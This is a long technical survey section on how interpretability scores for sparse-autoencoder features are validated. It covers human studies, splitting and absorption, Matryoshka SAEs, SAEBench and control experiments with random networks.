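Pach and colleagues tested the MS, the average similarity of the images that activate a feature, on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks. Workers compared two grids at a time, each containing the 16 images from ImageNet's training set that most activated a different feature. They answered the question "Which set of images looks more similar and focused on the same thing?"

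In the study, 71 users answered 1,000 questions. Three users answered each question, and the majority answer counted as the human judgement. Users earned two cents per answer, and the most active user gave 205 answers. The study drew features at random from CLIP's last layer, two SAEs for that layer, and an SAE for SigLIP, a similar model. All three SAEs had an expansion factor of 4 and $K = 20$.

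The MS agrees with the users if it is higher for the set they chose. The table groups the questions by the difference between the two features' scores, computed with DINOv2 as the image encoder. The last column shows how often an MS based on CLIP agreed with the users on the same questions.

| Difference in MS (DINOv2) | Questions | Agreement, DINOv2 | Agreement, CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 to 0.1 | 126 | 57% | 60% |
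| 0.1 to 0.2 | 134 | 66% | 66% |
| 0.2 to 0.3 | 116 | 71% | 74% |
| 0.3 to 0.4 | 125 | 81% | 82% |
| 0.4 to 0.5 | 116 | 85% | 87% |
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 114 | 93% | 87% |
| 0.6 to 0.7 | 122 | 94% | 94% |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | 84 | 96% | 96% |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | 63 | 100% | 100% |

Pach and colleagues report overall agreement of 82.8%, with a low of 56.6% in the first row. The overall figure assumes that differences are spread evenly between 0 and 0.9. Across the 1,000 questions actually asked, agreement was about 81%.

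Neither figure applies to two latents picked at random from one SAE, because most such pairs have similar scores. In the study's Matryoshka SAE, the MS has a standard deviation of 0.19. If the scores were roughly normally distributed, two random latents would differ by 0.21 on average, and the expected agreement, based on the rates in the table, would be about 70%.

For differences below 0.1, the MS hardly predicts what people will choose, since 56.6% agreement on 126 questions is within the range that coin flips could easily produce. Almost any sensible score would achieve the perfect agreement in the last row, because a difference of 0.8 requires one feature near the top of the scale and one near the bottom, such as close-up photographs of koalas against a mix of unrelated objects. The middle rows are the best evidence for the MS, because the comparisons there are neither trivial nor evenly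 balanced.

Replacing DINOv2 with CLIP barely changes overall agreement, which is again about 81%. This fits the earlier point that anisotropy inflates scores without changing their order much. But CLIP squeezes the scores into a narrower range, so a difference of the same size goes with higher agreement. When Pach and colleagues grouped the questions by score difference, those with a difference of 0.2 to 0.3 had 93% agreement under CLIP, compared with 71% under DINOv2.

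Majority voting also hides disagreement between users. If users made errors independently, a single user would have sided with the MS only about three quarters of the time. A survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), lists Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, as a way to measure whether people interpret the same thing consistently. If two users gave the same answer to 75% of two-choice questions, where chance alone gives 50%, kappa would be (0.75 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.5. We can't expect a score to match people much better than they match each other, so measuring kappa between users would show how much the MS could improve.

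### What the MS study leaves untested

Users chose which set of images looked "more similar", which is close to what the MS computes. A polka-dot latent responds to one concept, but its images can show such different objects that a user might say another set looks more similar. The study therefore supports the MS as a measure of how similar a set of images looks to people, but it is weaker evidence that the MS measures monosemanticity.

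The most useful comparison would be between features with the same MS. A latent for parrots and telephones can have the same score as one for "animals outdoors", so the MS can't be used to predict which one people would choose. If people consistently chose the second, that would confirm that the MS doesn't measure something they can see.

A single question also combines two judgements that are better kept separate. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) measures clarity (how easy it is to understand the common theme of a set of examples) separately from polysemanticity (whether the examples contain several distinct meanings). Its user studies compare each measure with human perception. Blurry photographs of many different dogs might score badly on clarity without being polysemantic, while a set made up half of parrots and half of telephones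 would be polysemantic even though each half was clear.

Users saw only the 16 images that activated a latent most strongly, while the average latent in the study's SAEs for CLIP is active on about 0.65% of images, or 6,500 in every million. Users also never had to name a concept. Two sets of images can look alike because they share colours and composition, even if no one can say what the feature stands for.

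The MS seems to be computed from ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, whereas users saw training images. If so, the agreement between the scores and users' judgements doesn't depend on using the same images for both, which makes the result more convincing.

The study contains no text features, and its result can't be assumed to apply to them. Pach and colleagues point out that a word's meaning is often clear only in context, whereas an image can activate a feature by itself. They leave a version of the MS for text to future work.

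### Predicting which image activates a unit

In an older line of research, people predict which images will activate part of a network more strongly. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) tested 767 units from nine vision models, where a unit is a neuron or a channel (a detector that a network applies at every position in an image). Each participant saw nine images that strongly activate a unit and nine that activate it least, then chose which of two further images activates it more. Random guessing would be right half the time.

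Every unit had about 30 participants. Each participant completed 40 trials, plus five obvious ones to check attention. Participants gave over 130,000 responses, of which 76,000 passed all the quality checks.

With natural images as references, participants chose correctly about 80% of the time for all nine models. *Understanding AI from the Inside* defines the utility of an explanation as the accuracy of people's predictions with it minus their accuracy without it. If participants would otherwise have guessed at random, the reference images had a utility of about 30 percentage points. Synthetic images, which researchers create by adjusting an image until it activates the unit strongly, helped less for every model. Larger models and larger training sets did not improve interpretability. None of the newer models was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, which was almost a decade old.

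The 80% accuracy applies only to extreme cases, because people chose between one of the most activating images in all of ImageNet and one of the least. Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the test on two models with less extreme images, from around the 99th, 95th and 85th percentiles of activation, and kept the reference images the same. Accuracy fell sharply even at the 99th percentile, and with synthetic references it was close to chance. The units people predicted well in the easy test were not reliably the ones they predicted well in the harder tests.

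This might underrate the units if their strongest activations formed a separate group with its own meaning. Zimmermann and colleagues therefore looked at the distributions of activations and found a single peak that tapered off smoothly. This makes a sharp switch in behaviour unlikely, but a unit could still have a second meaning, since the activations for two concepts can overlap and form a smooth curve.

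The fall in accuracy is a reason to doubt that the MS user study would have had equally good results with weaker activations. SAE latents may do better than raw units, but the same test wouldn't work for them unchanged. A latent that is active on 0.65% of images has an activation of zero at the 99th percentile, so the percentiles would have to be calculated from only the images that activate it.

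The prediction task also doesn't test whether a unit has one meaning. Suppose half of a unit's strongest images are parrots and half are telephones. Nine random references would include both more than 99% of the time, and a participant who saw both could correctly choose a parrot or a telephone over a ruler. The unit would get a high score despite being polysemantic. A rarer second meaning would lower the score more. If telephones made up 10% of the strongest images, 39% of reference sets would contain none, leaving participants who saw those sets no reason to choose a telephone.

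Zimmermann and colleagues also found no meaningful relation between how sparsely a unit activates and how easy it is to predict. In SAEs, by contrast, $K$ has a large effect on the MS. The two findings are compatible, because a unit that happens to be sparse in an ordinary network was not trained to be sparse. But the first finding shows that rare activation alone is not a sign of an interpretable unit.

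### A similarity model in place of the participants

Testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units in this way would take more than 200,000 responses and cost about $25,000. In 2024, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, replaced the participants with a formula, the Machine Interpretability Score (MIS). It uses the same task:

1. Measure the similarity of each of the two candidate images to all the references. This step uses DreamSim, an image similarity model whose training included human similarity judgements.
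2. For each candidate, subtract its average similarity to the least activating references from its average similarity to the most activating ones. Call the result $\Delta_+$ for the candidate that really does activate the unit more, and $\Delta_-$ for the other.
3. Convert the difference between the two into a probability of choosing correctly, $p = \sigma\big((\Delta_+ - \Delta_-)/0.16\big)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1.
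4. Average $p$ over 20 tasks for the unit.

Suppose the right candidate has an average similarity of 0.6 to the most activating references and 0.3 to the least activating ones, while the wrong one has 0.3 and 0.4. Then $\Delta_+ = 0.3$, $\Delta_- = -0.1$, and $p = \sigma(0.4/0.16) = 0.92$.

(The paper's formula multiplies by 0.16 instead of dividing. With similarities between −1 and 1, that version could never give a probability above 0.66, but the paper reports average scores of 0.99 for some groups of units. Division is probably what the code does.)

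Zimmermann and colleagues fitted only the constant 0.16 in the formula to the human data, using 5% of the units. Across all the units from 2023, the MIS has a correlation of 0.80 with human accuracy. They estimate that even a perfect predictor would reach only 0.82, because about 30 responses per unit give a noisy measure of human accuracy. When both the MIS and human accuracy are averaged over each model's units, the correlation is 0.98.

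These figures can be put on roughly the same scale as those from the MS study. If scores are normally distributed, a correlation of 0.80 means that the MIS and people would put two random units in the same order about 80% of the time. The equivalent estimate for the MS, using two random latents, was about 70%. The comparison isn't fair, because the MS was compared with the majority of three users instead of an average over 30, and the features and questions were also different. A fairer test would be to compute the MS with DreamSim as its encoder and compare it with the answers that Pach and colleagues collected, which they planned to release as a benchmark.

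Zimmermann and colleagues also used the MIS to predict how well people would do on new units. In both GoogLeNet and ResNet-50, they selected the 42 units with the highest MIS and the 42 with the lowest from those that nobody had yet tested. The average MIS was 0.99 for the high group in both models, and 0.63 and 0.59 for the low groups. In the experiment, 236 participants did best on the high group, worst on the low group, and in between on random units. Their accuracy was close to the predicted values, and the correlation across the new units was 0.85. This is the strongest validation of any automatic score in this section, because the researchers fixed the predictions before collecting the answers. However, the same group ran the study using the same task as in the original data, so it doesn't show that the MIS would predict people's performance with less extreme images.

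Because the MIS needs no human participants, it has been used to score more than 70 million units in 835 models. More accurate classifiers tended to have less interpretable units. The human study of nine models found no such relation for natural references, perhaps because it covered too few models to detect one. The new result depends on the MIS being accurate for hundreds of models on which nobody has checked it against human judgements.

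### Human ratings of text features

For text, one blinded annotator gave Bricken and colleagues' latents higher ratings than neurons, which doesn't show whether other people would agree. The result also doesn't test whether an automated score ranks individual latents correctly, because it only compares latents with neurons as groups.

The detection test for descriptions of latents is similar to the task in the vision experiments, except that a description replaces the reference images and a language model replaces the participants. Researchers could validate it in the same way, by choosing latents with very high and very low detection scores and asking people to make the same judgements from the same descriptions.

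Agreement in such a test would show that the language model is a good substitute for a human scorer, but not that the high-scoring latents are monosemantic, since people can also make correct predictions from a description that lists unrelated concepts. To test monosemanticity, raters would need to see passages from the full range of activations and count the unrelated concepts in them.

Mercorio and colleagues compared automated scores with human ratings and found that SFAL and fuzzing agreed with people about equally often. This suggests that replacing fuzzing with SFAL, which takes less compute, loses little accuracy, at least on average, though the two scores may make different mistakes.

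Researchers rely on language models largely because of cost. Zhang and Wang note that detection scoring with open models made the procedure about 150 times cheaper than the original simulation method with GPT-4. In the study of language-specific latents, scoring cost about 8 cents per latent. The human test of GoogLeNet would have cost about $3.60 per unit.

People could rate a random sample of latents instead of every one. If a score agrees with people about 80% of the time, 250 latents are enough to estimate that rate to within five percentage points. At $3.60 per latent, this would cost $900. The real cost would be higher because reading passages takes longer than looking at images, but still small compared with the cost of training a large SAE. The same sample could also test language models used as judges, such as those FADE uses to rate whether a text expresses a concept.

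### The FMS, separability and the TMS

The FMS and the separability score start from labels that may reflect human judgement about the texts but are not judgements about the latents. Whether either score agrees with human judgement about the latents therefore needs a separate test, which would be hard to design for both scores.

The FMS mainly measures concentration, which raters can't judge by looking at a single latent. A rater would call a perfectly pure latent monosemantic even if the SAE contained a copy of it that halved the FMS. This wouldn't mean that the rating or the score was wrong, since the rater is judging purity. A fair test would have to show raters several latents at once and ask whether one of them alone carries the concept.

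Human raters might agree with a separability score even when it is wrong. A latent that responds to four news topics at four distinct strengths gets a perfect separability score. A rater who saw only its strongest examples would read articles on a single topic and also judge the latent monosemantic. Any human test of this score needs to include weak activations, or it will miss such errors.

Filus and Pokuciński checked the TMS by comparing it with embedding-based measures and by deleting latents. They also showed the top nine images for selected latents and observed that the images were more coherent for high-scoring latents. The researchers judged this themselves, knowing the scores, and did not test it with independent raters.

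The TMS's correlation with the MS doesn't show that the TMS agrees with people. If the MS had a correlation of 0.8 with both people's ratings and the TMS, the correlation between people's ratings and the TMS could still be as low as 0.64 − 0.36 = 0.28. For one of the CLIP SAEs, the correlation between the TMS and the MS is only 0.22, so the TMS could disagree with people more often than it agrees. Disagreement seems most likely for concepts that appear in many contexts, because people can easily recognise them but they tend to get a low TMS.

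## How the choice of concept size changes the scores

A latent that is active on every picture of an animal is perfectly pure if the label is "animal". If the labels are instead "dog", "bird" and "fish", the same latent responds to three concepts.

Härle and colleagues acknowledge when they introduce the FMS that "monosemanticity depends on conceptual granularity". They suggest that decision trees capture this granularity well because the levels of a tree reflect levels of abstraction. This seems doubtful, since every question in a tree serves to predict the same label. A tree for "username" never tests whether a latent would fit "online identifier" better. Their ordinary SAE confuses usernames with email addresses, which is a fault if the two have separate labels but would be correct if one label covered both.

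### Feature splitting

The number of latents in an SAE strongly affects how broad its concepts are. In feature splitting, a wider SAE replaces one latent with several narrower ones. For example, a latent for punctuation marks may split into latents for question marks, full stops and commas.

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, studied splitting with a spelling task in which the concept is the first letter of a word. In one SAE for Gemma 2 2B, they found two latents for the letter L, one for lowercase and one for uppercase. To detect splitting, they added latents to a sparse probe one at a time and counted the concept as split if an extra latent raised the probe's F1 score by more than 0.03.

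They don't consider splitting a problem in itself, because a person can easily find both L latents and may even prefer to have two. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues are more worried about splitting in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025). If the language model uses the general concept of punctuation, an SAE with only the three narrow latents has no separate latent for it, and the concept is present only as a component of the three decoder directions.

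### Feature absorption

Feature absorption is harder to notice. The general latent still exists, but it is inactive on some inputs where a more specific latent is active.

Suppose a model represents "starts with S" as the direction (1, 0) and the word "short" as the direction (0, 1). Most words starting with S then give the activation vector (1, 0), while "short" gives (1, 1). Two SAEs can both reconstruct these vectors perfectly:

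| Word | Clean SAE: S latent, "short" latent | Absorbing SAE: S latent, "short" latent |
|---|---|---|
| "snake" | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| "short" | 1, 1 | 0, 1.41 |

In the absorbing SAE, the decoder direction of the "short" latent is (0.71, 0.71), which includes "starts with S". The encoder needs only the weights (1, −1) for the S latent and (0, 1.41) for the "short" latent, so absorption requires no extra latent. Total activity on "short" falls from 2 to 1.41, and the number of active latents from two to one, so the sparsity penalty favours absorption.

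Chanin and colleagues confirmed this in a toy model with four perpendicular concepts and four latents. When the concepts occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. They then made one concept, present on 5% of inputs, occur only with another, present on 25%. The latent for the more common concept stopped firing whenever the rarer one was present, so it missed a fifth of the inputs that contained its concept.

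The same pattern appears in an SAE with 16,000 latents for layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B. One latent looks like a detector for words starting with S and has an F1 score of 0.81, but it is inactive on "short", which the model can spell. A latent for variants of "short" is active instead. Its decoder direction is only about a fifth as well aligned with the "starts with S" direction as the main latent's, but it fires about five times as strongly, so it adds a similar amount of that direction. Setting this latent to zero affected the model's choice of first letter far more than zeroing any other latent. After the researchers removed the "starts with S" component from its decoder direction, zeroing it no longer had a significant effect. This is good evidence that the "short" latent was representing "starts with S" for that word in place of the main latent.

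To measure how common this is, Chanin and colleagues train a linear classifier for each letter on the model's raw activations. They look for tokens that the classifier gets right but on which none of the SAE's latents for that letter is active. They count such a token as absorbed if one other latent has by far the largest effect on the model's spelling and has a decoder direction at least slightly aligned with the classifier's. The absorption rate is the number of absorbed tokens divided by the number the classifier gets right.

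Every SAE tested showed absorption, and wider and sparser SAEs showed more. The measure undercounts absorption because it excludes cases in which several latents share the absorbed concept or the main latent is still weakly active. It also fails after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, because by then the model has moved the spelling information to a later token.

Making an SAE less sparse does not solve the problem, because it fills the holes in a latent's coverage but lowers its purity. The letter latents in sparse SAEs tended to have high precision and low recall, while those in less sparse SAEs tended to have low precision and high recall.

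Later work has extended the absorption measure but still tests it on first letters. SAEBench uses a version that also counts partial absorption and works in every layer. *Tree SAE* (2026) uses the same task and keeps the 0.03 threshold for splitting. Published absorption rates may therefore be weak evidence about concepts based on meaning, such as "animal" and "dog", although the argument from sparsity applies to any concept that implies another.

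### Effects on the FMS and the MS

The FMS is higher when a single latent carries the labelled concept, and the MS is higher when the images that activate a latent resemble each other. Splitting a concept across several latents can therefore lower the FMS and raise the MS.

Suppose an SAE for images has one "animal" latent, and a wider SAE replaces it with latents for dogs, birds and fish, which are equally common. Two images have a similarity of 0.7 if they show the same kind of animal and 0.3 if they show different kinds. The "animal" test compares animals with an equal number of other images. The "dog" test compares 100 dogs with 25 birds, 25 fish and 50 images without animals. The formulas then give these scores:

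| | One animal latent | Three narrower latents |
|---|---|---|
| FMS for "animal" | 1.00 | 0.28 |
| FMS for "dog" | 0.56 | 0.88 |
| MS of each latent | 0.43 | 0.70 |

For the label "animal", the split produces three pure latents that each cover a third of the concept, as in the earlier case, so the FMS falls to 0.28.

For the label "dog", the split raises accuracy from 0.75 to 1. But the FMS doesn't reach 1, because the bird latent also helps identify images that are not of a dog. With the dog latent removed, the bird latent alone gives an accuracy of 0.625, so the local score is only 0.75.

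The MS doesn't use a label, so changing the label can't affect it. It rises when a latent splits because each new latent's images are all of one kind. Splitting would therefore produce the pattern Pach and colleagues report, in which the best MS mostly rises with the expansion factor. That rise doesn't show that the wider SAEs represent any particular concept better.

Absorption affects the two scores differently. Suppose an SAE has an animal latent and a parrot latent, and parrots are a fifth of all animals. If both latents fire on parrots, the FMS for "animal" is 0.90 rather than 1 because the parrot latent also carries some information. If the parrot latent absorbs the parrots, so that the animal latent no longer fires on them, the animal latent's accuracy falls to 0.9, the local score falls from 0.8 to 0.6, and the global score falls to 0.95, which lowers the FMS to 0.70.

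With five equally common kinds of animal and the same similarities as before, the MS of the animal latent rises slightly, from 0.38 to 0.40, because the remaining images are a little less varied. The MS depends only on the images that activate a latent, so it can't detect images that should have activated it but didn't. An SAE's score can therefore improve while its general latents become less reliable.

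### The search for basic units

Even if concept size depends on the width of the SAE, a large enough SAE might reach a natural stopping point. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested this possibility in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (no unit breaks down into smaller ones).

One test of completeness inserted latents from larger SAEs into smaller ones. A latent that carries new information improves the smaller SAE's reconstruction, while one that duplicates something already there makes it worse because the SAE adds the same component twice. Similarity between decoder directions predicted which would happen, so it was used to sort the latents.

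Of the 1,536 latents in an SAE for GPT-2 small, 657 had no close match in a smaller SAE with 768 latents. One of these 657 activates on the phrase "make sure". On inputs where it is active, the smaller SAE's error is 0.59 higher than on other inputs, while the larger SAE's is only 0.29 higher. The smaller SAE is therefore incomplete.

To test whether latents are atomic, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the decoder directions of an SAE with 49,152 latents. The meta-SAE has 2,304 latents and uses an average of four to rebuild each direction. It broke a latent for Albert Einstein into parts for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given descriptions of a latent's parts, a language model picked the right latent from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The parts resembled the latents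 of an ordinary SAE of similar size.

The conclusion that wider SAEs build some latents out of more general parts is convincing, and absorption would explain why the Einstein latent contains "starts with E". But the meta-SAE explains only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions. Some of the unexplained variance could be information specific to Einstein that no combination of general parts captures. The language model also may not use the parts separately, even if a direction can be written as their sum.

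Even with these reservations, the two tests make it unlikely that any one width gives a canonical set, because smaller SAEs miss concepts and larger ones combine them. Leask and colleagues recommend trying several widths and choosing the one that suits the task. Since an SAE that is good for finding Einstein may be bad for finding scientists, a monosemanticity score needs a stated concept size.

### Matryoshka autoencoders

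Matryoshka SAEs try to avoid this choice by keeping broad and narrow concepts in one SAE. Bussmann and colleagues divide the latents into nested groups and add up the reconstruction errors of all the groups:

$$L = \sum_{m \in M} \Big\|x - b_d - \sum_{i \le m} f_i d_i\Big\|^2$$

Here $M$ is the list of group sizes, and the formula omits a term in the full loss that revives inactive latents. In the main experiment, the groups were the first 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536 latents. The loss trains the first group to reconstruct the input without the other latents, which favours general concepts.

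The "short" example shows why this discourages absorption. Suppose the first group contains only the S latent and the second contains both latents. In the clean SAE, the first group reconstructs (1, 1) as (1, 0), with a squared error of 1. In the absorbing SAE, the S latent is inactive, so the first group reconstructs nothing and its error is 2. The second group's error is zero in both SAEs. With a sparsity coefficient of $\lambda = 0.1$, absorption would lower the sparsity penalty by about 0.06 but add 1 to the error. If both latents first appear in the same group, however, absorption still gives the lower loss.

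Bussmann and colleagues compared Matryoshka SAEs for Gemma 2 2B with ordinary BatchTopK SAEs at an average of 40 active latents:

| | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Latents per first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variance explained | 72% | 70% |

For most purposes, a tenfold drop in absorption is worth losing two percentage points of explained variance, though training also took about 50% longer. The two types had comparable automated interpretability scores despite the large difference in absorption, probably because a latent that fails to fire on some examples of its concept is still easy to describe.

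*Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that nesting does not guarantee that an SAE will learn the same latents from one training run to the next.

### Matryoshka SAEs on SAEBench

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, compared seven types of SAE on eight measures, using more than 200 SAEs with 4,000 to 65,000 latents. Besides reconstruction, automated interpretability, sparse probing and absorption, the benchmark includes four tests that intervene on latents:

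- RAVEL tests whether changing latents can alter one attribute and leave others alone, such as making the model place Paris in Japan while it still associates Paris with French.
- Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts with a classifier trained on biased data and tests whether zeroing a few latents removes the bias.
- Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) zeroes the latents most relevant to one class and tests whether only the classifier for that class gets worse.
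- Unlearning tests whether suppressing latents can remove the model's knowledge of biology without harming other knowledge.

With 40 to 200 active latents, Matryoshka SAEs did best on absorption, RAVEL, sparse probing, SCR and TPP, even though TopK and BatchTopK SAEs reconstructed activations better at the same sparsity. ReLU SAEs also showed this mismatch. They had the worst reconstruction, but wide ones with more than 200 active latents scored highest on probing with a single latent.

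The effect of width also depends on the measure. Reconstruction and automated interpretability generally improved as SAEs grew, while absorption got worse for every type, though only slightly for Matryoshka. SCR scores also fell for most types but generally rose for Matryoshka. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that splitting causes the decline. This would also explain the better interpretability scores, since a narrow latent is easier to describe than a broad one.

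Part of Matryoshka's lead now looks less secure. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) audited six of the benchmark's measures and concluded that nobody should use SCR or TPP to evaluate SAEs. When the tests zeroed 500 latents, both scores fell during training, as if training made the SAEs worse. With 50 latents, repeated TPP tests of the same SAE gave scores with a standard deviation of 23% of the mean. In SAEs trained on synthetic data with known features, SCR correlated negatively with true quality when the test zeroed many latents.

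RAVEL's overall score was far more stable, varying by only 0.2% between repeats. The audit did not cover absorption, which Chanin treats as a test for one specific fault. A gap between 0.05 and 0.49 is unlikely to be noise, so the case for Matryoshka SAEs now rests mainly on absorption and RAVEL. That case is also limited to the models tested. Karvonen and colleagues did not find the SCR advantage in Pythia 160M, and they attribute this to the smaller model handling the concepts involved less well.

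### Concepts that vary continuously

Narrower labels can eventually separate dogs from birds, but colours shade into each other and the days of the week form a cycle. According to Leask and colleagues, Engels and colleagues found in 2024 that a cluster of SAE latents for GPT-2 reconstructs the activations for weekday names as a cycle.

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, looked for such shapes in Llama 3.1 8B. (A manifold is a smooth curve or surface, possibly in many dimensions.) They put different days, colours, temperatures or years into fixed sentence templates and plotted the activations. The days formed a loop, and the colours formed a curved surface organised by hue and lightness. Templates that keep everything else constant make smooth shapes easier to find, but the shapes also affect the model's output. The output changed smoothly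 when the researchers moved the activation gradually from the average for Wednesday to the average for Thursday.

An SAE can represent such a shape in several ways. In what Bhalla and colleagues call capture, a small, fixed group of latents spans the space that contains the shape, with all of them active at every point. Alternatively, each latent can cover one region of the shape. Between these two cases is what they call dilution, where many latents with overlapping regions are active together and no small group accounts for the whole shape.

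They trained SAEs of five types, including Matryoshka, and measured how much of each shape the best group of latents could reconstruct. The groups needed many more latents than the number of dimensions the shape occupies, so the SAEs were in the diluted state. For the shape that represents calendar years, most SAEs had some latents that respond to the final digit, and so fire on every tenth year, and others that carry information about the decade.

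The FMS gives odd results for concepts like these. Suppose an SAE tiles the days of the week neatly, with one latent for each day. For "Tuesday", the Tuesday latent has perfect accuracy. For "day of the week", the best latent has an accuracy of only 0.57, the local score is 0, and the global score is 0.79. The FMS is therefore 0.22, lower than the 0.25 that latents with no information about days would get.

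Purity is also hard to define here. If the seven days are spaced evenly around a circle and a latent points towards Monday, its activation is 1 on Monday, 0.62 on Sunday and Tuesday, and 0 on the other days. It is a pure Monday latent at a threshold of 0.8, but at a threshold of 0 it responds to three days. Calling it polysemantic would put it in the same category as a neuron that responds to both Korean text and HTTP requests, although it has no unrelated second meaning. Colours don't even have a natural list of labels, because an SAE can always divide a range of hues into narrower ones.

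A score for one feature and one concept can still show how well a latent detects a chosen point or range, such as "Tuesday" or "dark blue", but not how well the SAE represents days or colours as a whole. Measuring that requires scoring a group of latents, with new definitions of purity and concentration. For days of the week, a group is pure if its members are active only on those days, and concentrated if a few members reconstruct the whole loop of days. The reconstruction test of Bhalla and colleagues already measures this kind of concentration.

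The groups are difficult to find without labels because latents that tile the same shape may have very different decoder directions and rarely fire together. Bhalla and colleagues therefore fit a model of which pairs of latents tend to activate together and which tend to exclude each other, and treat strong links of either kind as signs of a group. In a small test on three known concepts, with three latents each, this separated the groups well, while similarity between decoder directions did not. They describe grouping latents after training as a workaround until someone develops methods that look for whole shapes from the start.

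## What the scores give to random and untrained controls

A score can be high for reasons unrelated to what the SAE or the network has learned. To check for this, researchers compute the same score for control features, which cannot have captured the network's concepts. If the controls score nearly as high, most of the score comes from something else, such as sparsity or patterns in the data.

Whether control latents score "nearly as high" as trained ones depends on the baseline. Suppose trained latents classify 72% of texts correctly and control latents classify 69%. The controls' accuracy is 96% of the trained latents' accuracy, but guessing is right half the time, so the controls have only 86% (19/22) of the trained latents' advantage over guessing. The baseline for the MS is the score of an equally active feature, and the baseline for the FMS is the 0.25 that uninformative latents get.

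### Autoencoders for random networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained TopK SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on randomised copies. One copy had the model's initial weights, from before training. In two others, they replaced each trained weight matrix with random numbers of the same mean and variance, and one of these kept the trained embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens at the model's input). They also ran the trained model with each token's embedding replaced by fresh noise every time the token occurred, so the SAE had nothing consistent to learn.

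They scored 100 latents per SAE by fuzzing, the test with highlighted words. For the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomised networks overlapped, while the scores with noise were close to chance. For the smallest model, the randomised networks scored worse relative to the trained one. Bricken and colleagues had also found that automated scores separated their trained one-layer model from a random one.

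The number of latents may explain why the gap narrows. With an expansion factor of 64, the SAEs have about 33,000 latents for the smallest model and 262,000 for the largest. Pythia's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, so only the larger SAEs have enough latents to represent every token separately.

The latents that Heap and colleagues print from the randomised copies do each respond to a single token, such as "small", "tasks" or "papers". A random network can produce latents like these because it still passes on structure from its input. Suppose an embedding is a sum of concept directions, $x = Dz$, where the columns of $D$ are the directions and $z$ is a list of strengths, mostly zero. Multiplying by a random matrix $W$ gives

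$$Wx = (WD)z$$

The directions are different, but the strengths are the same, so an SAE can still find a latent for "small".

Real layers also apply activation functions, which may add some apparent structure. In a toy experiment, Heap and colleagues passed data built from sparse concepts through a random two-layer network, and did the same with Gaussian noise, which has no such structure. SAEs reconstructed the outputs from the sparse data only slightly more sparsely than those from the noise. Good reconstruction from a few active latents is therefore weak evidence that the input contained sparse concepts.

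This control undermines the inference that a high-scoring latent represents something the network has learned to compute. The scores can still be right about purity, since a latent that responds only to the word "small" deserves a high purity score in any network.

How pure these latents are depends on whether the concept is taken to be a token or a meaning. One latent from layer 20 of a randomised copy activates on "Stark" in "Starkville", in the company name "Stark Raving Solutions" and in "Tony Stark". It detects the token perfectly, but the token refers to a different thing each time. The explainer described the latent as responding to people or entities with authority over something, which fits none of the three examples well.

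Heap and colleagues compared trained and random networks by computing the entropy of each latent's activation over the distinct tokens in its top examples. Entropy is 0 bits for a single token and 3 bits for an even spread over eight. It rose from layer to layer in the trained models and generally stayed low in the randomised copies. The latents for noise also had high entropy, so entropy alone doesn't separate trained networks from the controls. But only the trained network had latents with both high entropy and high fuzzing scores. These latents respond to many different tokens, and a single description still predicts when they activate.

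An SAE trained on a random network can match the average score of an SAE from a trained network without matching its best latents. Researchers who want to show that an SAE has found learned concepts should compare latents at the same entropy, or at least report entropy alongside the score. The random network is also of little use for testing how latents affect a model's output, because it predicts text very badly whether or not its latents are changed.

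### Autoencoders with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained language model and randomised parts of the SAE instead. They used three controls:

- With a frozen decoder, the decoder directions keep their random starting values, and training adjusts the encoder.
- With a soft-frozen decoder, each direction can move but has to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting value.
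- With a frozen encoder, the encoder weights stay random, and training adjusts only the decoder and the activation threshold.

The results are for BatchTopK SAEs with 73,728 latents, trained on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B with an average of 160 active latents. Each value is an average over three runs. RAVEL is SAEBench's test of targeted edits.

| | Variance explained | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | RAVEL |
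|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that their controls match fully trained SAEs, citing scores of 0.69 against 0.72 for probing and 0.73 against 0.72 for RAVEL. The controls' probing score comes from the frozen decoder and their RAVEL score from the soft-frozen decoder, and no single control does as well on both.

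The paper's own significance tests also favour the trained SAEs. Across two models and three layers, the trained SAEs were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing with one latent and 20 of 30 on RAVEL. Each SAE had only three runs, so some of the other differences are probably real too. The controls come surprisingly close to the trained SAEs, but saying they "match" overstates the result. The paper is more careful when it advises future researchers to read the gap on each measure separately instead of treating the controls as a single pass-or-fail test.

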